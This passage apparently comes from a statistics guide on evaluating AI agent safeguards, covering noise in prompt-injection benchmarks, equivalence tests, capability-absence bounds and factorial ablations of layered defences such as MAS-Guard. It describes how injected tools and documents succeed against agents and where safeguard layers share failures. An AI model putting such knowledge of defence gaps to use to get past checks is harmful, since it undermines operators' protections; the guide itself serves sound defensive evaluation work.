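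Changing only the seed altered about 10% of the verdicts on the agent Qwen3-32B, but most of the changes cancelled out, so its attack success rate varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds. With Llama-3.1-8B, two seeds disagreed on 14.2% of verdicts on average, and the success rate varied by 5 points across five seeds. Verdicts on commercial models varied even between identical runs, with two runs disagreeing on 13.8% of verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

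Fixing the seed hides this noise but doesn't remove it. When the researchers reran the benchmark on their own server with the same seed, they got the same 400 verdicts. Running it twice this way would give 800 results but no more information than the first 400.

Noise of this size can hide a modest effect. The benchmark's sandwich defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered attack success by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 points with another, so a single comparison could not settle whether it works.

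Bounite and Iklassov recovered the precision by averaging. They replaced the accidental order of the tools with a random order for each case, recorded it, and ran the whole benchmark under several such orders. If two runs disagree on a share I of the verdicts, and the cases vary independently, the average success rate over K runs of C cases has a standard deviation of

√( I / (2 × C × K) )

For Llama-3.1-8B, *I* was 13.6%. With 400 cases, the noise from reordering the tools is therefore 1.3 points for one run and about 0.5 points for an average of eight. These figures cover only the uncertainty in the success rate on these 400 cases. A claim about attacks in general is more uncertain because it also depends on which cases the benchmark includes.

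To test how much averaging runs improves detection, the researchers simulated defences of known strength by changing a random set of attacks in their data to failures. In 2,000 trials with a 3-point effect, a standard paired test on one run per arm detected the effect 29.5% of the time, while a test on six averaged runs per arm detected it every time. For a 2-point effect, the detection rates were 12.8% and 74.5%. All the trials drew on the same twelve runs, so the percentages are illustrative.

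They then tested the sandwich defence again, with a design fixed in advance and the same eight random orders in both arms. The defence lowered attack success under every order, by 4.8 points on average (p = 0.016 after correction for multiple tests). This design needs eight runs per arm instead of one, so a comparison takes 8 to 38 hours of GPU time on their hardware.

A seed can also act as a cluster, because one hash seed reorders the tools in all 400 cases at once, so the cases do not vary independently. The variance in the success rate of undefended agents was 1.7 times what it would have been with independent cases. When each case had its own random order, the ratio fell to 0.9. A test that treats the cases as independent would therefore understate the uncertainty in results from the benchmark's original ordering.

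Repeating the runs cannot average out the effect of a choice that stays the same in every run, such as the order in which tools are listed. When the researchers listed the tools in alphabetical order instead of reverse order, attack success on Llama-3.1-8B rose by 18.8 points. The malicious tools' names begin with capital letters, which sort before lowercase ones, so alphabetical order put them near the top of the list, where this agent tends to pick its tools.

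### Reporting what a null could have found

*Outcome Monitors* is a good example of how to report this. The system it tests warns an agent when a tool's result looks wrong and lists other tools to try. The researchers ran several controls that each changed one detail of the warning, such as its timing, and found no significant difference. For each control, they simulated 10,000 experiments at every candidate effect size, using the same kind of test as in the real analysis, to find the effect size that the comparison would detect 80% of the time. These sizes ranged from 17 to 23 points, as mentioned earlier.

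The paper's reported minimum detectable effects can be checked against its confidence intervals. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors, so the minimum detectable effect should be about 1.4 times the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. One of the null results came from 50 shop tasks in which the agent saw an order whose payments did not add up. The agent completed 35 tasks with the warnings and 35 without them, but nine tasks succeeded only with warnings and nine only without. The interval extends 16 percentage points each way, which implies a minimum detectable effect of 23 points, the same as the reported figure.

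The control on fault-free tasks tested whether needless warnings do harm, and the two arms had different outcomes in only 10 of its 114 pairs. Its interval extends 5.3 points each way, which implies a detectable effect of about 7.5 points, but the reported figure is 17. The simulation may have assumed that the arms would disagree more often than they did. Whatever the reason, this null result is considerably more informative than the reported figure suggests.

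An observed effect can be significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect. In the same series of experiments, restoring the list of alternative tools to the warning raised completion by 11.4 points (p = 0.028), although the stated minimum detectable effect for that design was about 18 points. An observed effect is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, but the true effect must be about 2.80 standard errors for the study to get a significant result 80% of the time.

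When the data have a complicated structure, the formulas in this section no longer fit, and simulation is the better method. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave AI agents private clues and had them trade in prediction markets, to see whether the price would end up at the truth. Several of the main findings are nulls. Letting the agents post comments, lengthening the market and telling them to trade strategically had no significant effect on accuracy. The first wave had 1,772 markets, but only twelve teams of agents played them, so the effective sample is much smaller than 1,772.

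Galanis avoided the standard formula because it would have ignored the teams and overstated the power. The simulation instead went through these steps:

1. Keep the experiment's design as it was and add an effect of a known size.
2. Generate new results by resampling the variation between teams and the variation within teams separately, so that markets played by the same team stay alike.
3. Analyse the new results with the same estimator and the same correction for few clusters as in the real analysis.
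4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the effect is significant.
5. Vary the effect until the count reaches 80%.

With no added effect, the test was significant in 4% to 7% of simulations. This is close to the expected 5%, so the test was working properly.

The outcome was the log error, which is zero if the final market price gives the truth a probability of 100% and 0.69 if it gives 50%. The design could detect an effect on average error of about 0.8 from comments and 2.0 from duration, or 7% and 17% of the outcome's standard deviation. Galanis calls both null results informative. The design could not detect an effect of the starting price at any size in the simulated range, so the null result for its average effect rules out very little.

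Galanis compared the smallest effect the study could detect with the median market's error, which is the most a prompt could remove. In the hardest version of the task, the median error was 0.69 and the study could detect a change of 0.36 from strategic prompting. A prompt that removed a little over half of the error would probably have shown up, so this null result is informative. In the second-hardest version, the median error was 0.28 and the detectable change was 0.38, so even a prompt that removed all of the error could have gone unnoticed.

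The figures for the median are less reliable than those for the average. Galanis calculated them by multiplying a standard error by 2.80 rather than by simulation, and that standard error came from resampling individual markets without accounting for teams. If markets played by the same team are similar, the true detectable effects are larger than reported, and the "informative" label for the hardest task may not be justified.

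Comparing the detectable effect with the largest possible one also works for safeguards. If the harm rate is already 1%, even a perfect new safeguard would typically reduce the number of harmful runs in 200 from two to zero. That difference is far from statistically significant, so there is no reason to run a test of that size.

### Power computed from the observed effect

After a null result, researchers sometimes put the observed effect into the power formula and report the answer as the study's power. This number is only the p-value in another form, so it doesn't show whether the study was large enough. John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey explained why in "The Abuse of Power" (*The American Statistician*, 2001).

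For a test based on the normal distribution, the p-value depends only on how many standard errors the observed effect is from zero. Power computed from the observed effect depends on the same number and nothing else, so each p-value has exactly one "observed power":

| p-value | Observed power |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.69 | 7% |

A non-significant result therefore always has an observed power of about 50% or less, so a researcher who hoped for an effect can say the study was underpowered whether it had 20 runs or 20,000.

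Among nonsignificant results, higher observed power means a smaller p-value. Some people make the opposite and worse mistake of concluding that the null hypothesis is probably true when a nonsignificant result has fairly high observed power. By this reasoning, a study with p = 0.06 would support "no effect" better than one with p = 0.69, although the first study's data fit "no effect" less well.

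The 4% power given for the ablation of A does not have this problem, because the example stipulates the true rates. It is also fine to calculate power after a study, provided the assumed effect is not taken from the result. Galanis estimated the noise from the experiment's own data and varied the effect independently. The "observed power" row in Kaur's proposed reporting template is useful despite its unfortunate name, because it is for the power to detect an effect fixed before the test.

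## Bounding the effect with confidence intervals and equivalence tests

Once the results are in, the confidence interval is more informative than a power calculation, which is mainly for planning. For the removal of safeguard A, the interval ran from about −2 to +4 points, so the data are compatible with a 3-point rise in harm but not an 8-point rise. A null result supports removing a safeguard only if every rise inside the interval is too small to matter.

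The equivalence margin is the largest difference that would still count as unimportant, and researchers should choose it before they see the data. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects as large as the margin.

### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 for comparing drugs. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as the margin, not that the effect is zero. A study with too few runs will usually fail to reject that hypothesis, and then the team can't claim equivalence.

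Call the margin Δ, the observed difference D and its standard error SE. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix Δ.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true effect is a rise of Δ or more. Reject it at the 5% level if (Δ − D) / SE is above 1.645.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true effect is a fall of Δ or more. Reject it if (D + Δ) / SE is above 1.645.
4. Conclude that the effect lies inside the margin only if both tests reject. The p-value to report is the larger of the two.

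When the team removed A, harmful runs rose from 2 to 4 in 200, so D is 1 point and SE is 1.21 points.

| Margin | Test against a rise this large | Test against a fall this large | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | p = 0.21 | p = 0.007 | Equivalence not shown |
| 5 points | p = 0.0005 | p < 0.0001 | Equivalent within 5 points |

Checking the 90% confidence interval is a quicker way to get the same answer. The test against a rise rejects when D + 1.645 × SE is below Δ, and the test against a fall rejects when D − 1.645 × SE is above −Δ. Those two expressions are the ends of the 90% interval, so TOST passes exactly when the interval lies between −Δ and Δ. For A, the interval runs from −1.0 to +3.0 points, which fits inside ±5 but not ±2.

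An equivalence test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval, which leaves 5% outside each end. The test combines two one-sided tests, one to rule out a large rise and one to rule out a large fall. The true effect can't be both, so only one of the two can be wrong, and the risk of a false claim of equivalence stays at 5%.

Daniël Lakens (2016), a psychologist who wrote software for these tests, points out that an ordinary test and an equivalence test together have four possible results:

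| | 90% interval inside the margin | 90% interval reaches outside the margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly different from zero | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
| Not significantly different from zero | Any effect is too small to matter | Undecided |

With a 2-point margin, the ablation of A belongs in the "undecided" cell.

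### The one-sided version

A team deciding whether to remove a safeguard only has to rule out a rise in harm, since a fall would be welcome. A non-inferiority test therefore drops the test against a fall and passes if the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin. (A stricter version uses the 95% interval.) For A the upper end is 3.0 points, so the results are the same as before.

The two versions differ little when harm is rare. The agent's harm rate with both safeguards on is 1%, so removing A could not lower it by 2 points.

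*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) used a non-inferiority test to compare two ways of showing tools to AI agents. One loaded the full catalogue of tools into the agent's context. The other, a "selective" interface, showed short descriptions and fetched the details when needed. The selective interface used about 4,000 fewer tokens per task, but it might have made the right tool harder to find. Wang set a margin of 10 percentage points for the loss in recall, the rate at which the right tool turned up. Over 72 matched pairs, recall was 1.4 points higher with the selective interface, with a 95% interval of 0 to 4.2 points, so the interface easily passed the test.

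"Non-inferior" is a weaker claim than "just as good", though people often treat the two as the same. *You don't understand non-inferiority trials and neither do I*, a post on the medical blog First10EM, suggests stating the conclusion as the amount of extra harm one would accept in exchange for a named benefit. For A, that would be "we accept up to 5 more harmful runs per hundred to save the cost of running A", which few teams would agree to when stated this way.

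### Absolute and ratio margins

The 5-point margin is large relative to the starting harm rate of 1%. It allows a rise to just under 6%, which is nearly six times as much harm and up to 50,000 extra harmful runs in a million. Even with the 2-point margin, harm could almost triple. If the harm rate started at 30%, a 2-point rise would be an increase of one fifteenth.

One remedy is to set the margin as a ratio, for instance that removing A must not double the harm rate. The observed ratio is 2, and its 90% interval, by the usual logarithmic method, runs from about 0.5 to 8, so the data are compatible with anything from a halving of the harm rate to an eightfold increase. If both true rates were 1%, a study would need about 2,500 runs per arm to show that harm less than doubles. With an absolute margin of 1 percentage point, which is also a doubling from 1%, it would need only about 1,200.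 The ratio margin requires more runs because the study must also estimate the base rate, and two harmful runs in 200 give a poor estimate of it.

A ratio is undefined if no harmful runs occur with the safeguard on, and even a tripling of an extremely rare and minor harm may not be worth preventing. Neither ratios nor absolute differences suit every case, so it is usually better to set the margin from the consequences. If the agent does a million runs a year and the operator would tolerate at most 1,000 extra harmful ones, the margin is 0.1 percentage points. Testing whether the effect of removing the safeguard stays within that margin would take about 122,000 runs per arm, so it helps to calculate the sample size before starting.

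### Intervals for rare harms

The calculations for A used the normal approximation, which fails completely when neither arm has any harmful runs. If both arms had 0 harmful runs in 200, the estimated standard error would be zero, the interval would run from 0 to 0, and the study would pass an equivalence test with any margin.

Newcombe's method avoids this. It calculates a Wilson interval for each arm's harm rate and combines the two into an interval for the difference. A Wilson interval keeps a sensible width even when the observed rate is zero. With no harmful runs in either arm, the 90% interval for the difference is about ±1.3 points. For A, it is −1.3 to +3.5 points, compared with −1.0 to +3.0 under the normal approximation, so A would meet a 3.2-point margin only under the normal approximation.

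Miettinen and Nurminen's score method is another good choice. It tests each candidate effect, using a standard error calculated as if that effect were true, and the interval contains the effects that the test doesn't reject. For a single harm rate, the Clopper–Pearson interval is the cautious option. Its coverage is never below the stated level, but it is often wider than necessary.

Resampling the data (bootstrapping) doesn't solve the problem, because it can't produce an event that never happened in the original sample. Wang's interval for recall came from a bootstrap, and its lower end is exactly 0, probably because the selective interface did worse in none of the task groups. A rare loss could easily have gone unseen in 72 pairs. The conclusion is still safe here, because even a cautious bound on the loss would be well under 10 points.

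### When no harm occurs at all

Suppose a team runs an agent n times and sees no harm. If the true harm rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. No harm in 200 runs means the harm rate is probably below 1.5%, and no harm in 3,000 runs means it is probably below 0.1%. The 3 becomes 4.7 if one run is harmful and 6.3 if two are.

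Here n has to be the number of independent runs. In the earlier example of ten runs on each of 20 tasks, the 200 runs gave about as much information as 105 independent ones, so the bound would be just under 3%.

This problem is central to claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, ICML 2026) treat such a claim as a one-sided test. The evaluator chooses a threshold rate p₀, runs n trials, counts the model's successes, k, and tests whether the true success rate is below p₀. The rule of three is the case where k is zero. They applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were underpowered for the thresholds implied by those evaluations' policy claims.

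If the threshold is 0.1% and the rule requires no successes in 2,995 trials, a model whose true rate is 0.05%, half the threshold, would pass only 22% of the time. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator would need to run about 19,400 trials and allow up to 12 successes.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a sequential test to reduce the number of trials. After each trial, the evaluator checks whether the results so far fit a rate at the threshold or a lower rate better, and stops once the evidence for either is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average, with the same guarantees. They also correct for testing several capabilities at once. Under the simplest correction (Bonferroni), a team that tests ten capabilities and wants at most a 5% risk of any false claim must test each at the 0.5% level, and the 3 in the rule of three becomes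 5.3.

Running more trials does not extend the bound to a different kind of task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes this point about capability tests. Performance on a standard set of questions predicts performance on other questions from the same set, but real-world tasks do not come from that set, and a model may do much better on them. Likewise, an attacker who keeps changing the prompt until something works is not sampling prompts from the evaluator's list.

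### Who sets the margin

Almost any study can pass or fail an equivalence test depending on the margin, so how the margin is chosen matters as much as the data. Lakens suggests that applied researchers can base it on costs and benefits. An effect is too small to matter if the costs of obtaining it outweigh its benefits. For a safeguard, that means comparing the harm it prevents with the money it costs, the delay it adds and the requests it wrongly blocks.

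In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered a margin of ±2 points in advance, judging this to be the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. The study tested whether scores on safety benchmarks, which are usually run on the bare model, hold up inside a scaffold. A scaffold is software that wraps a model, for instance by letting it use tools or by splitting a task among several copies of it. Gringras collected 62,808 responses from six models on four benchmarks and analysed 60,112 of them. Most of the excluded responses, 2,000 in all, came from the wrong version of Gemini.

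The bare models gave safe responses 75.9% of the time. The rate was 75.1% with ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and 75.0% with a scaffold in which a second agent criticises the first one's answers. Both drops are statistically significant, but their 90% confidence intervals (−1.2 to −0.3 and −1.4 to −0.3 percentage points) lie inside the equivalence margin, so both scaffolds count as equivalent to the bare model. A third scaffold, map-reduce, splits the question into parts for separate workers. It lowered the rate of safe responses by 7.3 points and was clearly not equivalent.

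The results for individual benchmarks are much less reassuring. These are the changes in the share of safe responses, in points, with the ones that pass the equivalence test in bold:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Agent with critic | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ (social bias) | **−0.21** | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | **+0.28** | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | **+0.63** | +4.13 | −19.35 |
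| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing the right requests) | −5.24 | **−0.48** | +6.68 |

Only 4 of the 12 comparisons pass. The critic made answers much worse on BBQ and better on TruthfulQA, and these effects nearly cancel in the average. An earlier blog post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, calls the aggregate equivalence misleading. That seems right, because an equivalence test on pooled results bounds only the average and cannot rule out opposite effects that cancel.

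The null result for map-reduce on sycophancy is inconclusive. The change is 0.24 points, about as small as ReAct's, but the 90% interval runs from −1.54 to +2.07, which extends slightly beyond the equivalence margin. The average again combines large changes in opposite directions, since Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

A margin can also be based on the claim under test. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) audited LatentMAS, a system in which AI agents exchange key-value caches instead of text. A key-value cache holds what a language model has computed about the text it has read so far. The developers of LatentMAS reported a gain of 2.8% over agents that exchange text and credited it to the "latent thoughts" in the cache. If they are right, giving the receiving agent the cache from a different question should hurt its accuracy.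 Cheng and colleagues made this swap and set the margin at ±2.8 points, so passing the equivalence test would mean that the content of the right cache contributes less than the whole claimed gain.

The unit of analysis was the random seed. Each seed gave one difference in accuracy, averaged over 500 questions per arm, and each test used the differences from five seeds. The intervals therefore describe how much the result varies across reruns of the same questions, and the conclusion applies to those questions.

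All seven tests on the Qwen3 models passed. On medical questions, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 75.2% with the right cache and 74.8% with the wrong one. The 90% confidence interval for the difference was −1.3 to +2.1 points. In one test, the right cache gave a statistically significant advantage of 1.5 points, which is too small to matter if one accepts the margin.

Two tests on another model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, had 90% intervals inside the margin, but Cheng and colleagues reported that equivalence was not established. The p-values were 0.033 and 0.046 before the planned Holm correction for multiple tests, which doubled the smaller one to 0.067. Checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the margin works only for a single uncorrected test.

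The 2.8-point margin may not have been strict enough. It is an average over nine benchmarks, and the developers' reported gains for the tasks and models in this part of the audit ranged from −1.6 to +2.3 points. All of these gains fall within the margin, so passing the equivalence test does not contradict the gain claimed for any single task. A concurrent audit by Zhang and Emu used a margin of ±1 point and could not establish equivalence. With that margin, only two of the seven Qwen3 intervals would have passed.

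The people who set the margin may have an interest in the result. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, mention a proposed publication policy in psychology under which an independent party would define or scrutinise the margin. That would make sense for safeguards, since a developer who saves money by removing one is poorly placed to judge how much extra harm is unimportant. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (2019) also warns that people can abuse equivalence tests. It recommends choosing the margin in advance and planning a non-inferiority test in case the ordinary test is not significant.

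Readers who reject the margin can still use the study if it reports the interval. *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Design* (2021) proposes an "equivalence confidence interval", which is in effect the smallest symmetric margin at which the study would pass an equivalence test. For A it is ±3.0 points by the normal approximation, so the study is good enough for a reader who would accept a margin of 4 points but not for one who would accept at most 2.

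### The objection that these tests lack power

Researchers often treat a non-significant test of a statistical model's assumption as proof that the assumption holds. Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Seeking evidence of absence*, argue that equivalence and non-inferiority tests of such assumptions keep the rate of false claims at the intended level but often have too little power to rule out violations that matter in practice. They suggest that sensitivity analysis, which shows how the conclusions change under violations of various sizes, may be more suitable than any hypothesis test.

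The objection applies to safeguards as well. In the agent where A has no effect, the harm rate is 1.5% with or without it. By the normal approximation, with 200 runs per arm, removing A would pass the one-sided test at a 2-point margin only about half the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 460 runs per arm, or about 1,830 with a 1-point margin. A team could therefore easily keep a useless safeguard because its study was too small to show that removing it was acceptable.

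Low power has a different consequence when the hypotheses are reversed. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of methods that compare changes over time between groups, considers this reversal for the standard check that two groups were on parallel trends before a policy began. It guarantees that the check has power against large violations, because a study with little data can no longer pass just by finding nothing. The survey adds that passing still doesn't guarantee valid confidence intervals for the policy's effect, which is what the researchers want to know. This limitation matters less for a safeguard, where the difference being tested is itself the quantity of interest.

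The reply seems convincing for safeguards, because small non-inferiority studies tend to err by keeping protection, not by removing it as small ordinary tests do. Low power is still a good reason to plan more runs or, if that is impossible, to publish the interval and leave the question open.

### Bayes factors

Some statisticians prefer to measure the evidence for "no effect" directly. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the effect is zero, divided by their probability if it is not. A value of 3 means the data are three times as likely under "no effect", so someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now give "no effect" a probability of 75%. A value near 1 indicates an absence of evidence, because the data barely distinguish the two hypotheses.

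The Bayes factor depends on how large the effect is assumed to be if it isn't zero, so the analyst has to supply a prior, a distribution of the sizes that seem plausible. Suppose the prior for the ablation of A is bell-shaped and centred on zero. If its standard deviation is 1 point, the Bayes factor is 1.1, which is almost no evidence either way. If its standard deviation is 5 points, the same data give a Bayes factor of 3.1, which by a common convention is substantial evidence that A has no effect, even though the true effect in this example is 1 point. The wider prior favours "no effect" because it gives more weight to large effects, which fit the data poorly.

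Pawel and colleagues applied equivalence tests and Bayes factors to 15 null results that a large cancer biology project had tried to replicate. By the non-significance criterion, which they criticised, 11 of the 15 replications succeeded. Only 4 succeeded in equivalence tests with a margin of 0.74 standard deviations, which a textbook classes as liberal. For 11 to succeed, the margin would have to be more than 2 standard deviations, a difference too large to call negligible. Only 1 succeeded when they required a Bayes factor above 3 in both the original study and the replication.

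That one was not among the four. In a pair of studies that began with Goetz and colleagues in 2011, the Bayes factors were 5 and 4.1, but the equivalence test narrowly failed in the original study (p = 0.06). No result therefore counted as a success under both methods. The methods can disagree because an equivalence test checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin, while these Bayes factors measure the evidence for an effect of exactly zero. Under both methods, most of the 15 results were inconclusive.

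Pawel and colleagues say that experts should set both the prior and the margin before they collect data. For safeguards, the margin is probably easier to defend. An operator can say how many extra harmful runs would be unacceptable, but few people could justify a whole distribution of likely effects. Lakens similarly criticizes default priors, which he considers useful only in fields where effects are very large.

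### Equivalence while the other safeguards are on

A flawed experiment can still pass an equivalence test, as Fukui's ceiling result did. Even a sound test with a strict margin bounds the effect only in the configuration that the team ran. If the other safeguards were on, a pass means that this safeguard adds little while they work, which could be because it is useless or because it is redundant.

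Cheng and colleagues faced the same ambiguity on standard benchmarks, where the receiving agent might ignore the content of the cache because it can solve the problem alone or because the channel carries nothing. So they built a task that the receiver could not solve alone, in which the sender saw four pairs of invented words and the receiver saw only a question about them. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly. With the cache from a different question, it got about 11% right, which is worse than guessing among the four options, because it tended to answer from the wrong list. Swapping the caches lowered accuracy by 89 points on this task but had no detectable effect on the benchmarks that the same model could solve by itself.

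With about 1,800 runs per arm, removing A while B is on would have an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. Passing would be correct, because the removal raises the true harm rate by only 1 point. But if B then failed, the harm rate would be 20% without A, compared with 2% with it.

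## Testing whether other safeguards do the same work

To show that a safeguard is redundant, a team needs to find that it has a large effect when the other safeguards are off and little or no effect when they are on. An ablation of the full system measures only the effect when they are on. For safeguards A and B, the team has to run all four conditions in the invented example, including the two that an ablation of A leaves out, which are A alone and neither safeguard.

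The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable AI models, reports that developers evaluate safeguards individually and in combination. Testing a safeguard alone helps find its particular weaknesses, and testing the combination gives a better picture of the deployed system. Comparing the results of the two kinds of test can provide evidence of redundancy.

### The interaction between two safeguards

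The interaction is the amount by which A's effect changes when B is switched on. With harm rates in percent, it is

interaction = (neither − A alone) − (B alone − both)

For the example, this gives (20 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 18 − 1 = 17 points. Swapping A and B gives the same answer.

A positive interaction means the safeguards overlap. A zero interaction means each prevents the same amount of harm whether or not the other is on, and a negative one means each prevents more harm when the other is on. The interaction is zero in the earlier agent in which A does nothing.

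The interaction combines four observed rates, so its standard error includes the noise in all four:

SE = √( [0.16 + 0.0196 + 0.0196 + 0.0099] / 200 ) = 3.2 points

The 95% interval is therefore about 11 to 23 points, and p is below one in a million. With 200 runs per arm, the team could not tell whether removing A raised harm, but the same number of runs per arm clearly shows that A's effect depends on B. (The total is now 800 runs instead of 400, because there are four arms.)

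A large interaction alone doesn't establish redundancy. If A lowered harm by 30 points with B off and by 13 points with B on, the interaction would also be 17 points, but A would still be preventing a lot of harm. The team also needs a non-inferiority test to show that A's effect with B on is too small to matter. The example passed with a margin of 5 points but not with 2, so the 800 runs show that B prevents most of the harm A would prevent on its own, but not whether it prevents nearly all of it.

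As with subgroups, finding that a safeguard has a significant effect on its own but not when safeguard B is also in place doesn't show that the two effects differ. The team has to test the interaction directly.

The team should run the condition with every safeguard off in a sandbox with simulated tools, since nothing is protecting the system. It should also check what happens to the inputs a removed safeguard would have handled, because deleting a stage can reroute them, as it did in BARBICAN.

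### How many runs an interaction needs

The sample-size formula for two harm rates extends to four. The bracket becomes the sum of all four variances, and the interaction replaces the difference:

n = 7.85 × 0.2091 / 0.17² = 57 runs per arm

An exact calculation would give a somewhat larger number, because three of the arms would have almost no harmful runs. That number would still be far below the 2,316 runs per arm needed to detect A's 1-point effect with B on.

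This may seem surprising, because interactions have a reputation for needing very large samples. The reputation comes from comparing them with main effects. The main effect of A is the average of its effects with B off and with B on, which is 9.5 points here. Suppose that all four arms have about the same variance per run, v, and n runs each. Then the standard errors are

main effect: √(v/n)
interaction: 2 × √(v/n)

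The average of the two effects of A has half as much noise as the difference between them. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times as many runs as detecting the main effect, and an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

Redundancy largely avoids this problem because it produces large interactions. If B fully compensates for the absence of A, A has no effect when B is on. The main effect is then half of A's effect with B off, while the interaction equals that full effect. The interaction is therefore twice as large as the main effect, which offsets its doubled standard error.

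Partial overlap is much harder to detect. Suppose B lowers harm only from 20% to 14%, and A lowers it to 2% with or without B. A's effect is 18 points with B off and 12 with B on, so A's main effect is 15 points and the interaction is 6. Detecting the main effect takes about 28 runs per arm, and detecting the interaction takes about 700. A small study that finds no significant interaction therefore hasn't shown that the safeguards work separately.

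### Percentage points and ratios

Two safeguards that work independently will also look redundant in percentage points. Suppose 20% of runs are harmful with neither safeguard, A and B each let through a tenth of the harm, and whether A misses an attack has nothing to do with whether B does. Then A alone leaves 2% of runs harmful, and adding B leaves 0.2%. B would remove 18 points on its own but removes only 1.8 when added to A.

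| | Independent misses | The example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| A alone | 2% | 2% |
| B alone | 2% | 2% |
| Both | 0.2% | 1% |
| Removing A with B off | +18 points (10 times the harm) | +18 points (10 times the harm) |
| Removing A with B on | +1.8 points (10 times the harm) | +1 point (twice the harm) |
| Interaction in points | 16.2 | 17 |

The interactions are almost the same, because once B has removed most of the harm, A has little left to prevent. But the ratios are very different. If A and B miss independently, removing A multiplies the harm by ten whether B is on or off. In the example, removing A multiplies the harm by ten with B off but only by two with B on.

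Statisticians call percentage points the additive scale and ratios the multiplicative scale. Two safeguards can interact on one scale but not the other, so anyone making a claim about whether they interact should name the scale.

The 1% in the example points to shared failures, meaning attacks that defeat both safeguards. In every hundred runs, 2 get past A and 10 get past B. If the misses were unrelated, a tenth of the runs that got past A would also get past B, but half of them do. This could happen if both safeguards used the same underlying model or looked for the same suspicious phrases. Multiplying the two miss rates to predict the harm rate of the full system would give 0.2%, a fifth of the true figure.

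However, 200 runs per arm are too few to establish shared failures. Removing A multiplies harm by 10 in one case and by 2 in the other, a ratio of 5. The 95% interval for this ratio, calculated on the log scale, runs from about 0.7 to 36. It includes 1, which would mean independent misses. The study would need about 610 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 5.

The better scale depends on the question. An operator who wants to know how many extra harmful runs removing A would cause needs percentage points. Ratios are more useful for testing whether the safeguards fail together, and they may carry over better to stronger attacks. If the undefended harm rate rose to 60% and each independent safeguard still let through a tenth, removing A with B on would raise the harm rate by 5.4 points instead of 1.8, but would still multiply it by ten. Publishing all four harm rates lets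 readers use either scale.

### Running every combination

A factorial experiment runs every combination of safeguards, which makes eight conditions for three safeguards. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, did this for a defence of systems in which several AI agents work together. It has three layers:

- A-Guard screens what an agent reads for injected instructions and checks that its actions match what the user wants.
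- The deterministic checks enforce fixed rules in code, such as which agents may send messages to each other.
- The semantic checks use a language model to judge whether a message fits the sender's and receiver's roles.

One of their benchmarks, AgentLeak, has 666 adversarial cases that test whether agents leak private information. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent, the share of cases with a leak was:

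| Other layers active | Without A-Guard | With A-Guard | Effect of A-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.1% | 10.2% | 12.9 points |
| Deterministic | 22.8% | 11.0% | 11.8 points |
| Semantic | 5.7% | 4.4% | 1.3 points |
| Both | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.0 points |

A-Guard stops more than half of the leaks on its own but makes no difference to the leak rate when both other layers are on. The interaction is 12.9 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 18, treating the arms as independent samples. The factorial also shows that the semantic checks are the backup, since A-Guard still lowers the leak rate by 11.8 points when added to the deterministic checks but by only 1.3 when added to the semantic ones.

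The leak rates also show this overlap. Used alone, A-Guard misses 44% of leaks. If its misses were unrelated to the other layers' misses, adding it would have cut the leak rate from 5.0% to about 2.2%. The rate stayed at 5.0%, and a rough test against independence gives p of about 0.003.

One safeguard can make another redundant without being redundant itself, even though the interaction between them is the same in both directions. The semantic checks lower leaks by 17.4 points when used alone and by 6.0 points when the other two layers are on. A team facing only these leaks could drop A-Guard much more easily than the semantic checks.

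The semantic checks had an unusual advantage on AgentLeak, though, because the researchers generated a separate policy for each case from the benchmark's own list of permitted and forbidden information. Few companies could write policies that precise. With vaguer policies, A-Guard might have had more left to catch.

A-Guard had no backup on another benchmark, OverThink, in which a retrieved document contains puzzles meant to waste the agent's reasoning. It lowered attack success from 34.5% to zero on its own and from 34.8% to zero beside the other layers. The other layers could not help because the researchers had given them no content rules for this benchmark. A team that looked only at the AgentLeak results, where A-Guard was redundant, might remove it and lose the only layer that stopped the OverThink attacks.

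### Checking what the interaction is made of

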